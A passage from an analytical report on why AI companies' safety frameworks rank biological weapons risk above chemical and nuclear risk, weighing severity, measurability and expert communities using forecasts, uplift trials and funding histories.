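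The rule could change soon. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, though its models' ability in cyberattacks prompted the revision. OpenAI was still applying the existing levels on 30 October 2026, when it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of its main model for biologists and drug developers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical risk because it passed the indicative thresholds in three of four tests, after an adjustment for questions the model refused to answer. OpenAI cautioned that the tests did not fully examine the model's capacity to cause biological harm. It didn't need chemical results to give the joint rating. The model's score on a medicinal chemistry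 test rose from 28.9 per cent for the previous version to 49.6 per cent, but OpenAI reported that as a measure of its usefulness to scientists.

### What forecasters expect

The probabilities can't be worked out from past attacks, so some researchers have asked people to estimate them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament on the risk of global disasters before 2100. The participants included specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The table gives the median answers for two dangers and two levels of harm.

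| Danger by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity | 8% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens kill at least a tenth of humanity | 3% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Engineered pathogens cause human extinction | 1% | 0.01% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters in the tournament thought nuclear weapons were the greater danger when the harm considered was the death of a tenth of humanity. For extinction, only the specialists ranked engineered pathogens first. The ranking again depends on the level of harm considered. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord considered the permanent loss of humanity's potential, a threshold close to extinction. He put the risk over the next century at about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Ord's ranking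 fits the companies' priorities much better than the tournament's does, and people who care most about extinction have good reason to worry more about biology.

None of these estimates is solid. Specialists may exaggerate the danger they study, or they may know more about it than others do, and the tournament's results don't show which. People are also bad at distinguishing between very small probabilities, so the gap between 0.01 and 0.07 per cent may mean little. The nuclear figures mostly cover war between states, not a terrorist building a bomb with a chatbot's help.

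A later survey by the same institute, from 2025, is closer to the companies' concern. The median specialist estimated a 0.3 per cent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models matched a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Even the lower figure implies an average of at least 300 deaths a year, more than the hypothetical chemical attacks would cause. This is probably the best numerical support for the severity argument, although it rests on opinions about an event with no precedent.

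The tournament's main risks and Ord's list both leave out chemical weapons. That is reasonable in work on human survival, which no plausible chemical attack threatens. However, readers who base their priorities on this literature will find estimates for biology and nuclear war but no comparable ones for chemical weapons.

### Nuclear weapons don't fit

If risks were ranked by severity, nuclear weapons would be at or near the top. The Office of Technology Assessment called them the most massively destructive weapons that can be built. It estimated that one Hiroshima-sized bomb would kill at least 23,000 people, nearly three times its highest estimate for nerve agent, and the bomb would also destroy much of the city. One such bomb would exceed either of OpenAI's cut-offs.

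Yet both companies prioritize chemical weapons over nuclear ones in their frameworks. OpenAI uses five tests to decide whether to track a risk, and a nuclear explosion clearly passes the two about the harm itself. If nuclear weapons failed a test, it must have been one about what AI adds or whether that can be measured.

The companies say they treat nuclear weapons differently because the materials are hard to get and, in OpenAI's case, also because of secrecy. Neither company claims that a nuclear attack would do too little harm.

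The severity argument could still hold if it took probability into account. A terrorist group is very unlikely to obtain the material for a bomb, so the expected harm may well be small however many people the bomb would kill. But if the low odds of a nuclear attack count against studying nuclear weapons, the much higher odds of a chemical attack should count in favour of studying chemical ones. A company can't consistently rank biology above chemistry by the size of the worst case and then rank chemistry above nuclear weapons by likelihood, unless it calculates the expected harm for all three. Neither company has published that calculation.

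Another defence is that a pandemic has no fixed limit, while one bomb destroys one city. This may be a good reason to put biology ahead of nuclear weapons, but it does not explain why chemical weapons, whose effects are also local and much smaller, come ahead of nuclear ones.

Both companies treat radiological weapons together with nuclear ones, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought their effects were much more like those of chemical weapons, because they poison people and contaminate land without destroying buildings. The 12 radiological attacks in the terrorism database injured nobody. A company that cared only about the number of deaths could reasonably leave radiological weapons until last, even though they are the one domain in which Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift. OpenAI's single category for nuclear and radiological weapons combines a kind that can destroy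 a city with the kind that has been the least deadly of the four on the record so far.

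## The case that biology is where AI changes most and can be tested

Severity can't explain why AI companies put chemical weapons ahead of nuclear ones. The reasons they give are materials and secrecy, which both affect tractability, meaning how much additional work would help to measure or reduce a risk. The tractability case for biology has two parts. First, a chatbot mainly supplies knowledge, so it should add the most danger where a lack of knowledge is what stops people. Second, researchers can measure what a chatbot adds in biology but can't easily do so elsewhere.

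### Where knowledge is the obstacle

Someone who wants a weapon has to know what to do, have the skill to do it, get the materials and avoid being caught. The binding constraint is whichever of these hurdles stops most people who try, and help with any other hurdle achieves little. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a group that must clear the knowledge hurdle and then the rest.

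| Invented group | Clears the knowledge hurdle | Clears every other hurdle | Succeeds without AI | Succeeds with perfect advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chemical | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| Biological | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

Perfect advice makes the nuclear group five times as likely to succeed, but its chances stay tiny. The chemical group's chances double, because half of such groups already knew enough. The biological group becomes a hundred times as likely to succeed, and its chances now exceed the chemical group's. Whatever the real numbers are, advice can't add much danger where most people already know enough or where something else stops nearly everyone.

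Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a threat limited by materials, because few organisations outside governments could build or hide the plant needed to make them. When Gupta and colleagues recruited novices for their trial, they required at least one relevant college course for the chemical, biological and radiological parts but set no minimum for the nuclear part. They reasoned that entry-level physics teaches little about weapons and that the main danger is someone obtaining the material illicitly, which no course covers.

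The knowledge needed to make chemical weapons is old. Armies mass-produced the best-known agents generations ago, and critics of the 2022 drug-discovery experiment argued that an attacker would gain almost nothing from a new one. Treaty declarations, inspections and export licences control many of the ingredients. But materials may not be the only obstacle. The sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and its own plant, yet its attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than 20 people. If a lack of practical skill held the sect back, good advice might have helped it.

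Anthropic argues that the material barriers in biology have been falling. Synthetic DNA has become cheaper, suppliers sell standard kits, and ordinary laboratory equipment is easy to get. Governments still restrict the most dangerous pathogens, and many DNA firms screen their customers, but neither control is as strict as those on plutonium. In its view, the remaining barriers are knowledge and skill, and AI models lower them.

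Past plots fit this picture loosely. Gupta and colleagues used a database of plots in which the plotters apparently intended to release an agent. The plotters went on to use one in 214 of 387 chemical plots (55 per cent), 23 of 89 biological plots (26 per cent) and 3 of 42 radiological plots (7 per cent). Most biological plots therefore ended before an attack, whereas most chemical plots led to some kind of attack but did limited harm. Only 11 of the 387 chemical plots caused 100 or more casualties. These counts don't show which hurdle stopped anyone, and they leave out undiscovered plots.

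The biological case is weak in how it uses the word "knowledge", because much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words. In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic reported that experts generally think tacit knowledge matters, though some suggest that its importance as a barrier may be overstated. Counting this skill separately makes a large difference in the invented table. Suppose that 1 in 5 biological groups know enough and that 1 in 20 of those have the necessary hands-on skill, which gives the same 1 in 100. If a chatbot can supply only the knowledge, perfect advice makes success five times as likely, as it does for the nuclear group.

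### A bomb designed from library books

In the spring of 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret test of how far a country could get towards building a nuclear bomb using public knowledge. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, describes what the government has released about this "Nth Country Experiment". The name came from analysts who had begun to write of an "Nth" country getting the bomb instead of guessing which would be next.

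The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics, and told them to design a weapon with a militarily significant explosive yield. They could use the laboratory's computers but could read only unclassified literature. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the project the next year for a regular job at the laboratory. The committee overseeing the work communicated with them only in writing, so that no one would accidentally give hints, even through facial expressions.

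Dobson and Selden took three years to deliver a complete bomb design, and they learned only after their final briefing at the laboratory whether it would have worked. Dobson later recalled being told that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima bomb.

Two or three people with a library produced the design. But the laboratory estimated that the facilities to make the explosive material would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, in the money of the time, with a staff of several hundred. According to the same report, producing that material was the major expense of the whole weapon.

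Later history partly supports this. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Five states had tested a bomb by the end of 1964, and nine have nuclear weapons now, although physics departments around the world have kept training people like Dobson and Selden. Design knowledge alone did not spread the weapons. Scarce material can't be the whole explanation, though, because many countries that could have built a bomb decided they didn't need one or relied on an ally's weapons.

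The experiment doesn't rule out lack of knowledge as an obstacle for novices. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited its report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. OpenAI says the information and expertise needed to make a working weapon are "significant, and classified". This mostly doesn't contradict the Livermore result, because a paper design is only the first step toward a working weapon. An AI model might one day do the work of the talented physicists, but whoever used it would still have to make the weapon, and the Livermore team only had to estimate what that would cost.

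American officials have never treated the design as harmless. The Department of Energy still withholds the list of open publications that the physicists used. The National Security Archive has appealed some of the department's other redactions, but it agrees that design information deserves special protection. It still considers access to material the most significant barrier. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons work, thought that a very skilled terrorist group with a lot of resources could build a bomb.

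### Buying and hiding also take knowledge

Knowledge and materials are less separate than the companies suggest. Getting controlled material in secret requires choosing suppliers, arranging money and transport, and avoiding police attention. A model that is good at planning could help with all of this, so it might lower the materials barrier as well as the knowledge one.

OpenAI accepts this point in its definitions. Its nuclear research category covers speeding up access to a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected", as well as developing one. In biology, it says it tests how well a model can use tools for tasks such as ordering materials online. If procurement counts as something AI could change in biology, scarce ingredients can't fully justify setting chemical and nuclear weapons aside.

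Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct public test of this. Specialists in terrorism and crime graded the practical side of each plan, and scientists graded the technical side. In chemistry, participants who first planned alone and then revised their plans with the model improved the practical side, though not quite enough to count as material uplift, and did not improve the technical side. This modest result matches the objection's prediction that where the science is already available, any help will be in the planning.

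The nuclear part of the trial covered only obtaining and moving material, and the model provided no meaningful uplift. The researchers also looked at 23 known cases in which thieves or insiders took highly dangerous nuclear material, which the authorities recovered in 19 cases. The true recovery rate is probably lower, because undiscovered thefts would not be in the record. Still, such material seems hard both to obtain and to keep.

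Novices may be the wrong people to worry about when it comes to nuclear risk. Companies' thresholds mostly concern people with basic training, who will almost certainly never have a source of plutonium, with or without a chatbot. A government might, and a small one could well lack engineers. Until 2026 Anthropic had a higher threshold that covered help to state programmes with moderate resources, but in May 2025 it described its work on that threshold as preliminary. If AI's main contribution to nuclear risk were to let a state run a secret programme with fewer specialists, a trial that recruited people with no background in the subject would not detect this.

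### OpenAI's five criteria

The other half of the tractability case concerns measurement. OpenAI makes it an explicit condition in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The company based its five criteria for tracking a risk partly on Meta's framework. In full, they are:

1. Plausible: there is a causal path by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm.
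2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would reach the company's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: people could not already cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those resources, using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once it had begun.

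OpenAI has not published a judgement of each type of weapon on each criterion. It tracks biology and chemistry as one category, which implies that the pair meets all five criteria, and its remarks on nuclear weapons provide some of the other judgements. In the table, "OpenAI" marks judgements that the company has stated or that follow from what it tracks, and "Inferred" marks judgements that go beyond what it has published.

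| Criterion | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes, as part of the joint category (OpenAI) | Doubtful for small groups, because of the material (inferred) |
| Measurable | Yes (OpenAI) | Biological tests stand in (OpenAI); direct tests are possible (inferred) | Not fully, outside classified work (OpenAI) |
| Severe | Yes (OpenAI) | Less than biological (OpenAI); only the worst attacks would reach the threshold (inferred) | Yes (OpenAI) |
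| Net new | Yes (OpenAI) | Only for attacks much larger than past ones (inferred) | Yes, for a terrorist bomb (inferred) |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Irremediable, for the worst new agents (OpenAI) | Instantaneous (inferred) | Instantaneous (inferred) |

A capability must meet every criterion to be on OpenAI's tracked list. Nuclear weapons fail on measurability, and perhaps on plausibility, since OpenAI also mentions the physical barriers. Unlike the other four criteria, measurability depends on the researchers' tools rather than the danger itself, so a grave danger can fail it for reasons unrelated to its likelihood.

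OpenAI can later move a risk from its research list to its tracked list, so the research list is a reasonable interim step if someone does the work needed to move the risk. OpenAI promises to review each research category periodically but sets no deadline for developing a test for it.

The fourth criterion, that a risk be net new, is the hardest for chemical weapons to meet. Terrorists used them hundreds of times before 2021, so a chatbot that helped someone repeat one of those attacks would not create a new kind of risk. But OpenAI's wording also allows for new scale, lower cost and less capable attackers, and no terrorist has yet killed thousands of people with a chemical weapon. A chemical attack can therefore count as net new, but only if it is far worse than any on record.

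### What biologists have measured

Biological risk meets the measurability criterion because people have measured it with several increasingly expensive methods. OpenAI distinguishes automated tests, which it can run on every model, from "deep dives" such as expert questioning and outside studies. Its example of an outside study is a biology laboratory trial.

Automated tests are the cheapest kind of test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on several existing biology benchmarks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. It reports that access to a model raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, though the two groups did about equally well on one long virology test. The work was all done on a computer, so the study measured whether novices could get correct answers from a model, without requiring them to use those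 answers.

Anthropic's 2025 planning trial tested something closer to the real danger. Participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. Scores varied by about plus or minus 13 points both with and without the model. Anthropic had judged that a fivefold uplift would mean significant additional risk, but it said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world.

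Laboratory experiments can test whether AI helps people do biological work. Anthropic's 2024 pilot, with eight participants, found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well on the fairly basic tasks, with or without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared people using ChatGPT and the internet with people using only the internet on a harmless three-day procedure, but its ten participants were too few to settle the question.

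*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. Together, the tasks stood in for the work of making a virus. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant belonged to.

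Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was well within chance, and with only nine successes among 153 people, the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

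Participants without AI came to believe more strongly that it would have helped them, while those who had it thought it less helpful as the weeks passed. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

This trial supports one half of the tractability argument and weakens the other. Everyone had the equipment and materials, and 94 per cent still failed, so these novices were limited by knowledge and skill. The AI models of mid-2025 didn't remove that limit, though the result may not hold for the stronger models released since. The two kinds of test also gave very different results. A model multiplied scores on written plans by 2.5, but in laboratory work the same year, with different tasks, the best models made little difference. Under OpenAI's criterion, tests should "closely track" the potential for harm. Biology does not obviously have such tests yet, but it has several imperfect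 ones that researchers can compare.

Some developers have also changed what they measure. The uplift trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* compared the new model with a similar one that anyone could already download, and found no gain. This comparison helps in deciding whether a release adds risk, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no model. If every developer used the last release as its baseline, small gains could add up without any trial detecting them.

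### The chemical trials

Researchers have published comparable trials for chemistry, but these tested only written work. Meta reported one in its 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Teams of two, with little or moderate training, had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack, with or without a Llama 3 model. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning marked the plans. Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or for the chemical and biological scenarios separately.

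Few people cite Meta's trial as evidence about chemical risk. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies, eight of them purely biological, one mainly biological and one mixed, but leave out Meta's. In its 2025 index of seven AI companies, the Future of Life Institute credits only Anthropic with an uplift trial, which was on biological weapons. Meta had released newer models by then, which may be why it received no credit.

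The trial by Gupta and colleagues is the fullest test of chemistry so far. Its 527 participants, roughly 120 to 140 in each domain, were split into three groups. One planned without the model, another planned with it from the start, and a third planned without it for a day and then revised with its help. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. This strict rule makes a false alarm unlikely but misses some smaller effects.

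Chemistry did not meet that threshold, even though experts judged the model's help to be of expert standard in 69 per cent of the chemical cases, against 19 per cent of the biological ones. The reason may be that people with a search engine could already find most of the chemistry, so expert help added little to their plans. If so, this would support the view that lack of knowledge isn't what limits people trying to make chemical weapons. A test of the model alone would have given the wrong answer about chemistry, because the model looked dangerous until researchers compared it with what people could do without it.

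The researchers found the least cause for concern in biology, where there was neither material uplift nor much expert-standard help. This result counts against the claim that AI changes most in biology, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result from a year earlier. However, the trials used different models, tasks and marking schemes, and Anthropic did not have to meet the same strict rule. The radiological result is also hard to explain by binding constraints, since both companies say that materials limit radiological attackers. A trial on paper can show that a plan improved, but not that anyone could obtain what it called for. After the trial, the researchers retrained the model and updated its filters, and when they retested it, it no longer exceeded their radiological limits.

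| Trial | Domain | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Biological and chemical | Teams of two | Written plans | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Biological | 8 to 10 in each group | Written plans | 63% with AI, 25% without |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | Biological | 10 | Laboratory work | Too small to tell |
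| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Biological | 57 | Computer tasks | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without |
| Hong and colleagues | Biological | 153 | Laboratory work | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | All four | 527 | Written plans | Material uplift in the radiological domain only |

None of the chemical work in the table took place in a laboratory. Governments may have done more, but Anthropic's May 2025 system card doesn't state whether the British and American institutes whose chemical analysis it used worked with human participants or only questioned the model.

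### Did the tests come first?

Good tests of AI's biological risk mostly came after biology had become a priority, which suggests that measurability does not explain the attention it received. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), a sceptical review, found that every study comparing AI with ordinary internet access had reported no significant increase in risk. It also stressed that knowledge is only one part of what a biological attack requires. By then OpenAI had been rating its models for such dangers for a year. Developers responded to the weak early results by paying for larger and more realistic biological trials, a sensible response if they were already concerned about the risk.

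Researchers now have many measurements, but these are still rough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, would have developers state what a small uplift trial can and can't show. Gupta and colleagues note that no model report had fully met the standard. Researchers have made biology measurable through a long series of partial successes, each of which cost money.

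The nuclear weapons risk from AI is hard to measure because the important knowledge is classified, as the earlier debates over testing showed. No AI company could overcome that legal barrier on its own, however much it spent.

Chemical testing faces no similar obstacle. Gupta and colleagues used the same design for chemistry and biology, with 12 technical experts for each. They invited more than 7,000 people to find enough participants for all four domains, but chemistry took no more effort than biology. In 2025, Anthropic said that biology came first, but didn't claim that chemistry was hard to test. OpenAI uses biological scores for both domains, so it has less reason to build a chemical test.

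A defender could answer that laboratory trials suit biology better, because novices can work with harmless material that behaves much like the dangerous kind. This is a real advantage. Chemists could probably find harmless tasks of similar difficulty, but someone would have to design them, test them on experts and pay for the laboratory. For biology, the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues. So did Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, and a chemical trial would have been outside its purpose.

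## The case that attention follows organised experts

AI companies may have looked hardest at the risk whose specialists were nearby, knew what they wanted to measure and had funding. This third explanation concerns the people who study the weapons, whereas severity and tractability concern the weapons themselves. Work on chemical weapons risk doesn't seem to have a funder like Sentinel Bio.

### What Haas meant by an epistemic community

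The political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community in *Introduction* (1992) as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge policymakers need about it. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that motivate them to act, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, standards for judging evidence, and practices for dealing with those problems.

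Haas argues that officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem can't predict where their choices would lead, so they ask specialists to interpret it. In his account, the specialists answer from their own view of the world, which influences the policies officials consider and what they believe their interests are. If these specialists gain power inside ministries and international bodies, their influence becomes part of how those institutions work.

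Haas was explaining why states cooperate, and his contributors wrote about subjects such as whaling, the ozone layer and trade in services. Applying his idea to AI companies stretches it, but in 2022 and 2023 those companies were in much the same position as the officials he described. The dangers of what they had built lay mostly outside their own expertise, and they had to decide quickly how to respond. If the idea holds for companies, they should give a risk more attention when recognised experts are available, agree about the problem and offer tools that a company can use.

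Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticised most later research on the theory for looking narrowly at groups of scientists, often in single case studies. Comparing several kinds of weapon at least avoids relying on a single case, because the same companies dealt with all of them in the same years.

In one of the original case studies, *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credited American arms-control experts with a key part in creating the international understanding behind nuclear arms control. He thought these experts were several factions with common rivals, so an expert community can apparently be influential without agreeing on everything.

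### The people who wrote the biological tests

Outside organisations helped with at least six of the ten biological evaluations in Anthropic's May 2025 system card. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with roots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the virology questions and a test related to the screening of DNA orders. It also worked with Anthropic, the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science on two long virology tasks. Deloitte's biosecurity staff wrote 33 knowledge questions, interviewed the models over three days and marked the planning trial.

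They supplied points of comparison as well as questions. SecureBio had already given its virology questions to experts, who averaged 22.1 per cent, so Anthropic could see that its models did better. For Deloitte's questions, Anthropic had answers from novices, people with relevant degrees and specialists with doctorates. It would have worried if a model had matched the experts on 27 of the 33 questions, but both new models did so on only 17. Anthropic considered the human marking unreliable, so these scores are rough, but a safety team could still run the tests before a release.

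Private money had built up this community before chatbots became a concern. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019. It has also funded SecureBio, and in 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity.

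The same funder had close ties to the AI companies. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and gained a seat on its board. Dario Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions before he co-founded Anthropic, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Through these ties, AI developers who wanted to ask someone about weapons could easily get an introduction to the biosecurity specialists, though the ties don't show that a funder told a company what to test.

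In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945, brought together more than 50 experts on AI and biology, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), participants broadly agreed that chatbots may lower barriers for novices and that specialised design tools may extend what experts can do. They also favoured similar remedies, including screening DNA orders.

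They were much less sure how to measure any of this. Some stressed that hands-on skill and the variability of biology make it hard to say how much a model helps. One participant noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and had used models from 2022. So the group had the shared causal beliefs and common practices that Haas described, but it had not settled its standards of evidence.

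### Chemistry had the stronger institution

Formal organisation alone does not explain why AI companies turned to biology first, because chemistry is the more formally organised field. The OPCW has inspectors, laboratories, a Nobel Peace Prize and a standing board of scientific advisers. The biological weapons treaty has no such board. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, held a trial meeting on AI in Trieste to show what such a board could do. According to the partnership, 38 technical experts from 32 countries took part.

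The OPCW's advisers noticed AI early. Most of the history in this table comes from OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a working group set up by the organisation's director-general.

| Date | What the OPCW or its advisers did |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Advisers note the growing databases of chemicals |
| 2017 | A workshop in Brazil discusses uses of AI |
| 2018 | Advisers devote a section of their report to big data, informatics and AI |
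| June 2022 | Advisers hold a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry |
| February 2023 | Advisers urge the OPCW to follow AI-assisted chemistry closely |
| April 2024 | Ten outside experts meet staff in The Hague |
| October 2024 | Morocco and the OPCW hold a conference in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 member states |
| January to December 2025 | The working group on AI meets and drafts its report |
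| March 2026 | The working group publishes 16 recommendations |

The AI developers IBM and Google DeepMind did attend the April 2024 meeting, as did the consultancy Accenture, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a group of nongovernmental organisations that follows the OPCW's work. The working group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the advisory board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. It heard 26 presentations, 13 of them from invited experts. The advisory board was due to receive summaries of the group's meetings at its next session, which the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) lists for 5 to 8 May 2026.

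The chemists saw AI as a useful tool for the OPCW as well as a risk. Eight of the group's 16 recommendations concern how the OPCW could use AI, for example to process the declarations that states submit, identify chemicals from sensor data or train inspectors. The group also warned that people could misuse language models and synthesis-planning software, and it asked the OPCW to draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities. It recommended partnerships to make AI developers more aware of the treaty.

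As that last recommendation shows, the OPCW was still being advised to get to know the developers in March 2026, two and a half years after the first company thresholds. None of the 16 recommendations was for it to write a test that a company could run on a chatbot. The OPCW had good reasons not to write one, since it answers to governments and its inspectors check what governments declare. A novice asking a chatbot for help is a matter for national police, and the OPCW has no authority over the company that runs the chatbot.

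Chemists outside the OPCW had no obvious body to speak for them on AI either. The invitations Ekins received in April 2022, a month after his team published its demonstration, included one to a seminar that biologists were already running at Rutgers University on the ethics of reducing global catastrophic biological risks. Several companies, institutes and government bodies also contacted his firm about working together.

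### Nuclear expertise and its shrinking private funds

Nuclear weapons have the oldest expert community of the three, but it is split. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos and Livermore employ most of the Americans who know how the weapons work, and those people need permission to publish. The laboratories also test Anthropic's models, through the National Nuclear Security Administration. Arms-control institutes and universities employ researchers who publish constantly, mostly about deterrence, treaties and crises between states. The laboratory staff could write a very good test of a chatbot but couldn't release it, while the institute and university researchers would have trouble writing one.

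The public half depends heavily on a few foundations. In 1984 the MacArthur Foundation set out to encourage independent nuclear research by drawing in new people and disciplines. Over four decades it made nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. In effect, it deliberately built an epistemic community, much as Open Philanthropy later did in biosecurity.

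The MacArthur Foundation has since left the field. It made its last nuclear grants in 2022 and expected all the projects to finish in 2024, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that MacArthur's board had aimed to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate stockpiles by 2025, but decided that it no longer had a "line of sight" to that goal. The association, a MacArthur grantee, plainly regretted the decision.

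Toma (2022) estimated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that private funders gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Other counts put MacArthur's share nearer half. Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023 because a newer funder, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give around $10 million a year.

That forecast was too hopeful. Longview's plans relied on the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and in 2023 Longview had only about half a million dollars to give for nuclear policy. Open Philanthropy didn't fill the gap, because it had chosen to focus on AI safety and biosecurity. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy, for its article *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding*, that nuclear security faced the most acute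 difficulties of the fields MacArthur was leaving.

Some money has come back. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview and other donors launched a consortium with $10.2 million to spend over two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). That is about a third of what MacArthur alone used to give each year. The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, and the consortium chose 12 projects worth $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). The promising proposals came to more than $68 million (Longview Philanthropy, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*), so the consortium funded about 8 per cent of them by value.

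The 12 projects cover subjects such as escalation, weapons in space and China's arsenal. One title mentions emerging technologies, and none mentions AI. With so little money, funders understandably put the danger of war between states first, but that choice leaves hardly anyone outside government with a grant to study whether a chatbot could help someone get a nuclear weapon.

The dates don't fit the idea that companies simply follow philanthropy. Private nuclear funding was falling in 2023, when OpenAI put nuclear weapons in its tracked category. It was recovering slightly in April 2025, when OpenAI removed them, a week before the consortium's launch. If private money matters, it works slowly, by determining years in advance which specialists are available when a company seeks advice.

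### Who the experts are used to worrying about

| | Biology | Chemistry | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to AI developers and their funders | Close: outside groups write company tests, and one large funder has backed both sides | Few: some meetings, and a recommendation in 2026 to build more | Mainly one government agency's work with Anthropic |
| Main employers | Universities, nonprofits, consultancies, health and defence agencies | Industry, defence laboratories, the OPCW | Government laboratories, arms-control institutes, universities |
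| Habitual adversary | States, and since 2001 also individuals and small groups | Mostly states | Mostly states, with some work on terrorists |
| Secrecy | Moderate: specialists withhold dangerous details | Moderate: states' declarations are often confidential | Very high on weapon design, lower on policy |
| Readiness to publish on AI | High, including trials and scores | High on policy and on using AI, low on tests of chatbots | High on command and control, very low on acquisition |

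The type of adversary that experts had in mind may matter most here. Companies that sell chatbots worry about misuse by their customers, most of whom are individuals. The anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI eventually blamed on a single American scientist, gave biosecurity specialists reason to think about what one person in a laboratory might do. They were already considering that kind of person when companies began to define a threshold around someone with a basic science degree.

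Nuclear specialists have also thought hard about terrorists. Toma counts the Nuclear Security Summits, at which governments promised to secure dangerous material, among the field's recent successes. But the specialists' main remedy was to lock up plutonium and uranium, which an AI company can't do. Biologists had a remedy that an AI company could use, since it can test a model's knowledge and block some of its answers.

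Chemical weapons are harder to fit to this reasoning, because the sect that attacked Tokyo with sarin in 1995 was the kind of group AI companies fear. American defence and emergency planners studied the attack closely, but they wrote mainly for the people who would respond to the next one, and few had any reason to meet an AI developer.

### Did the experts come first?

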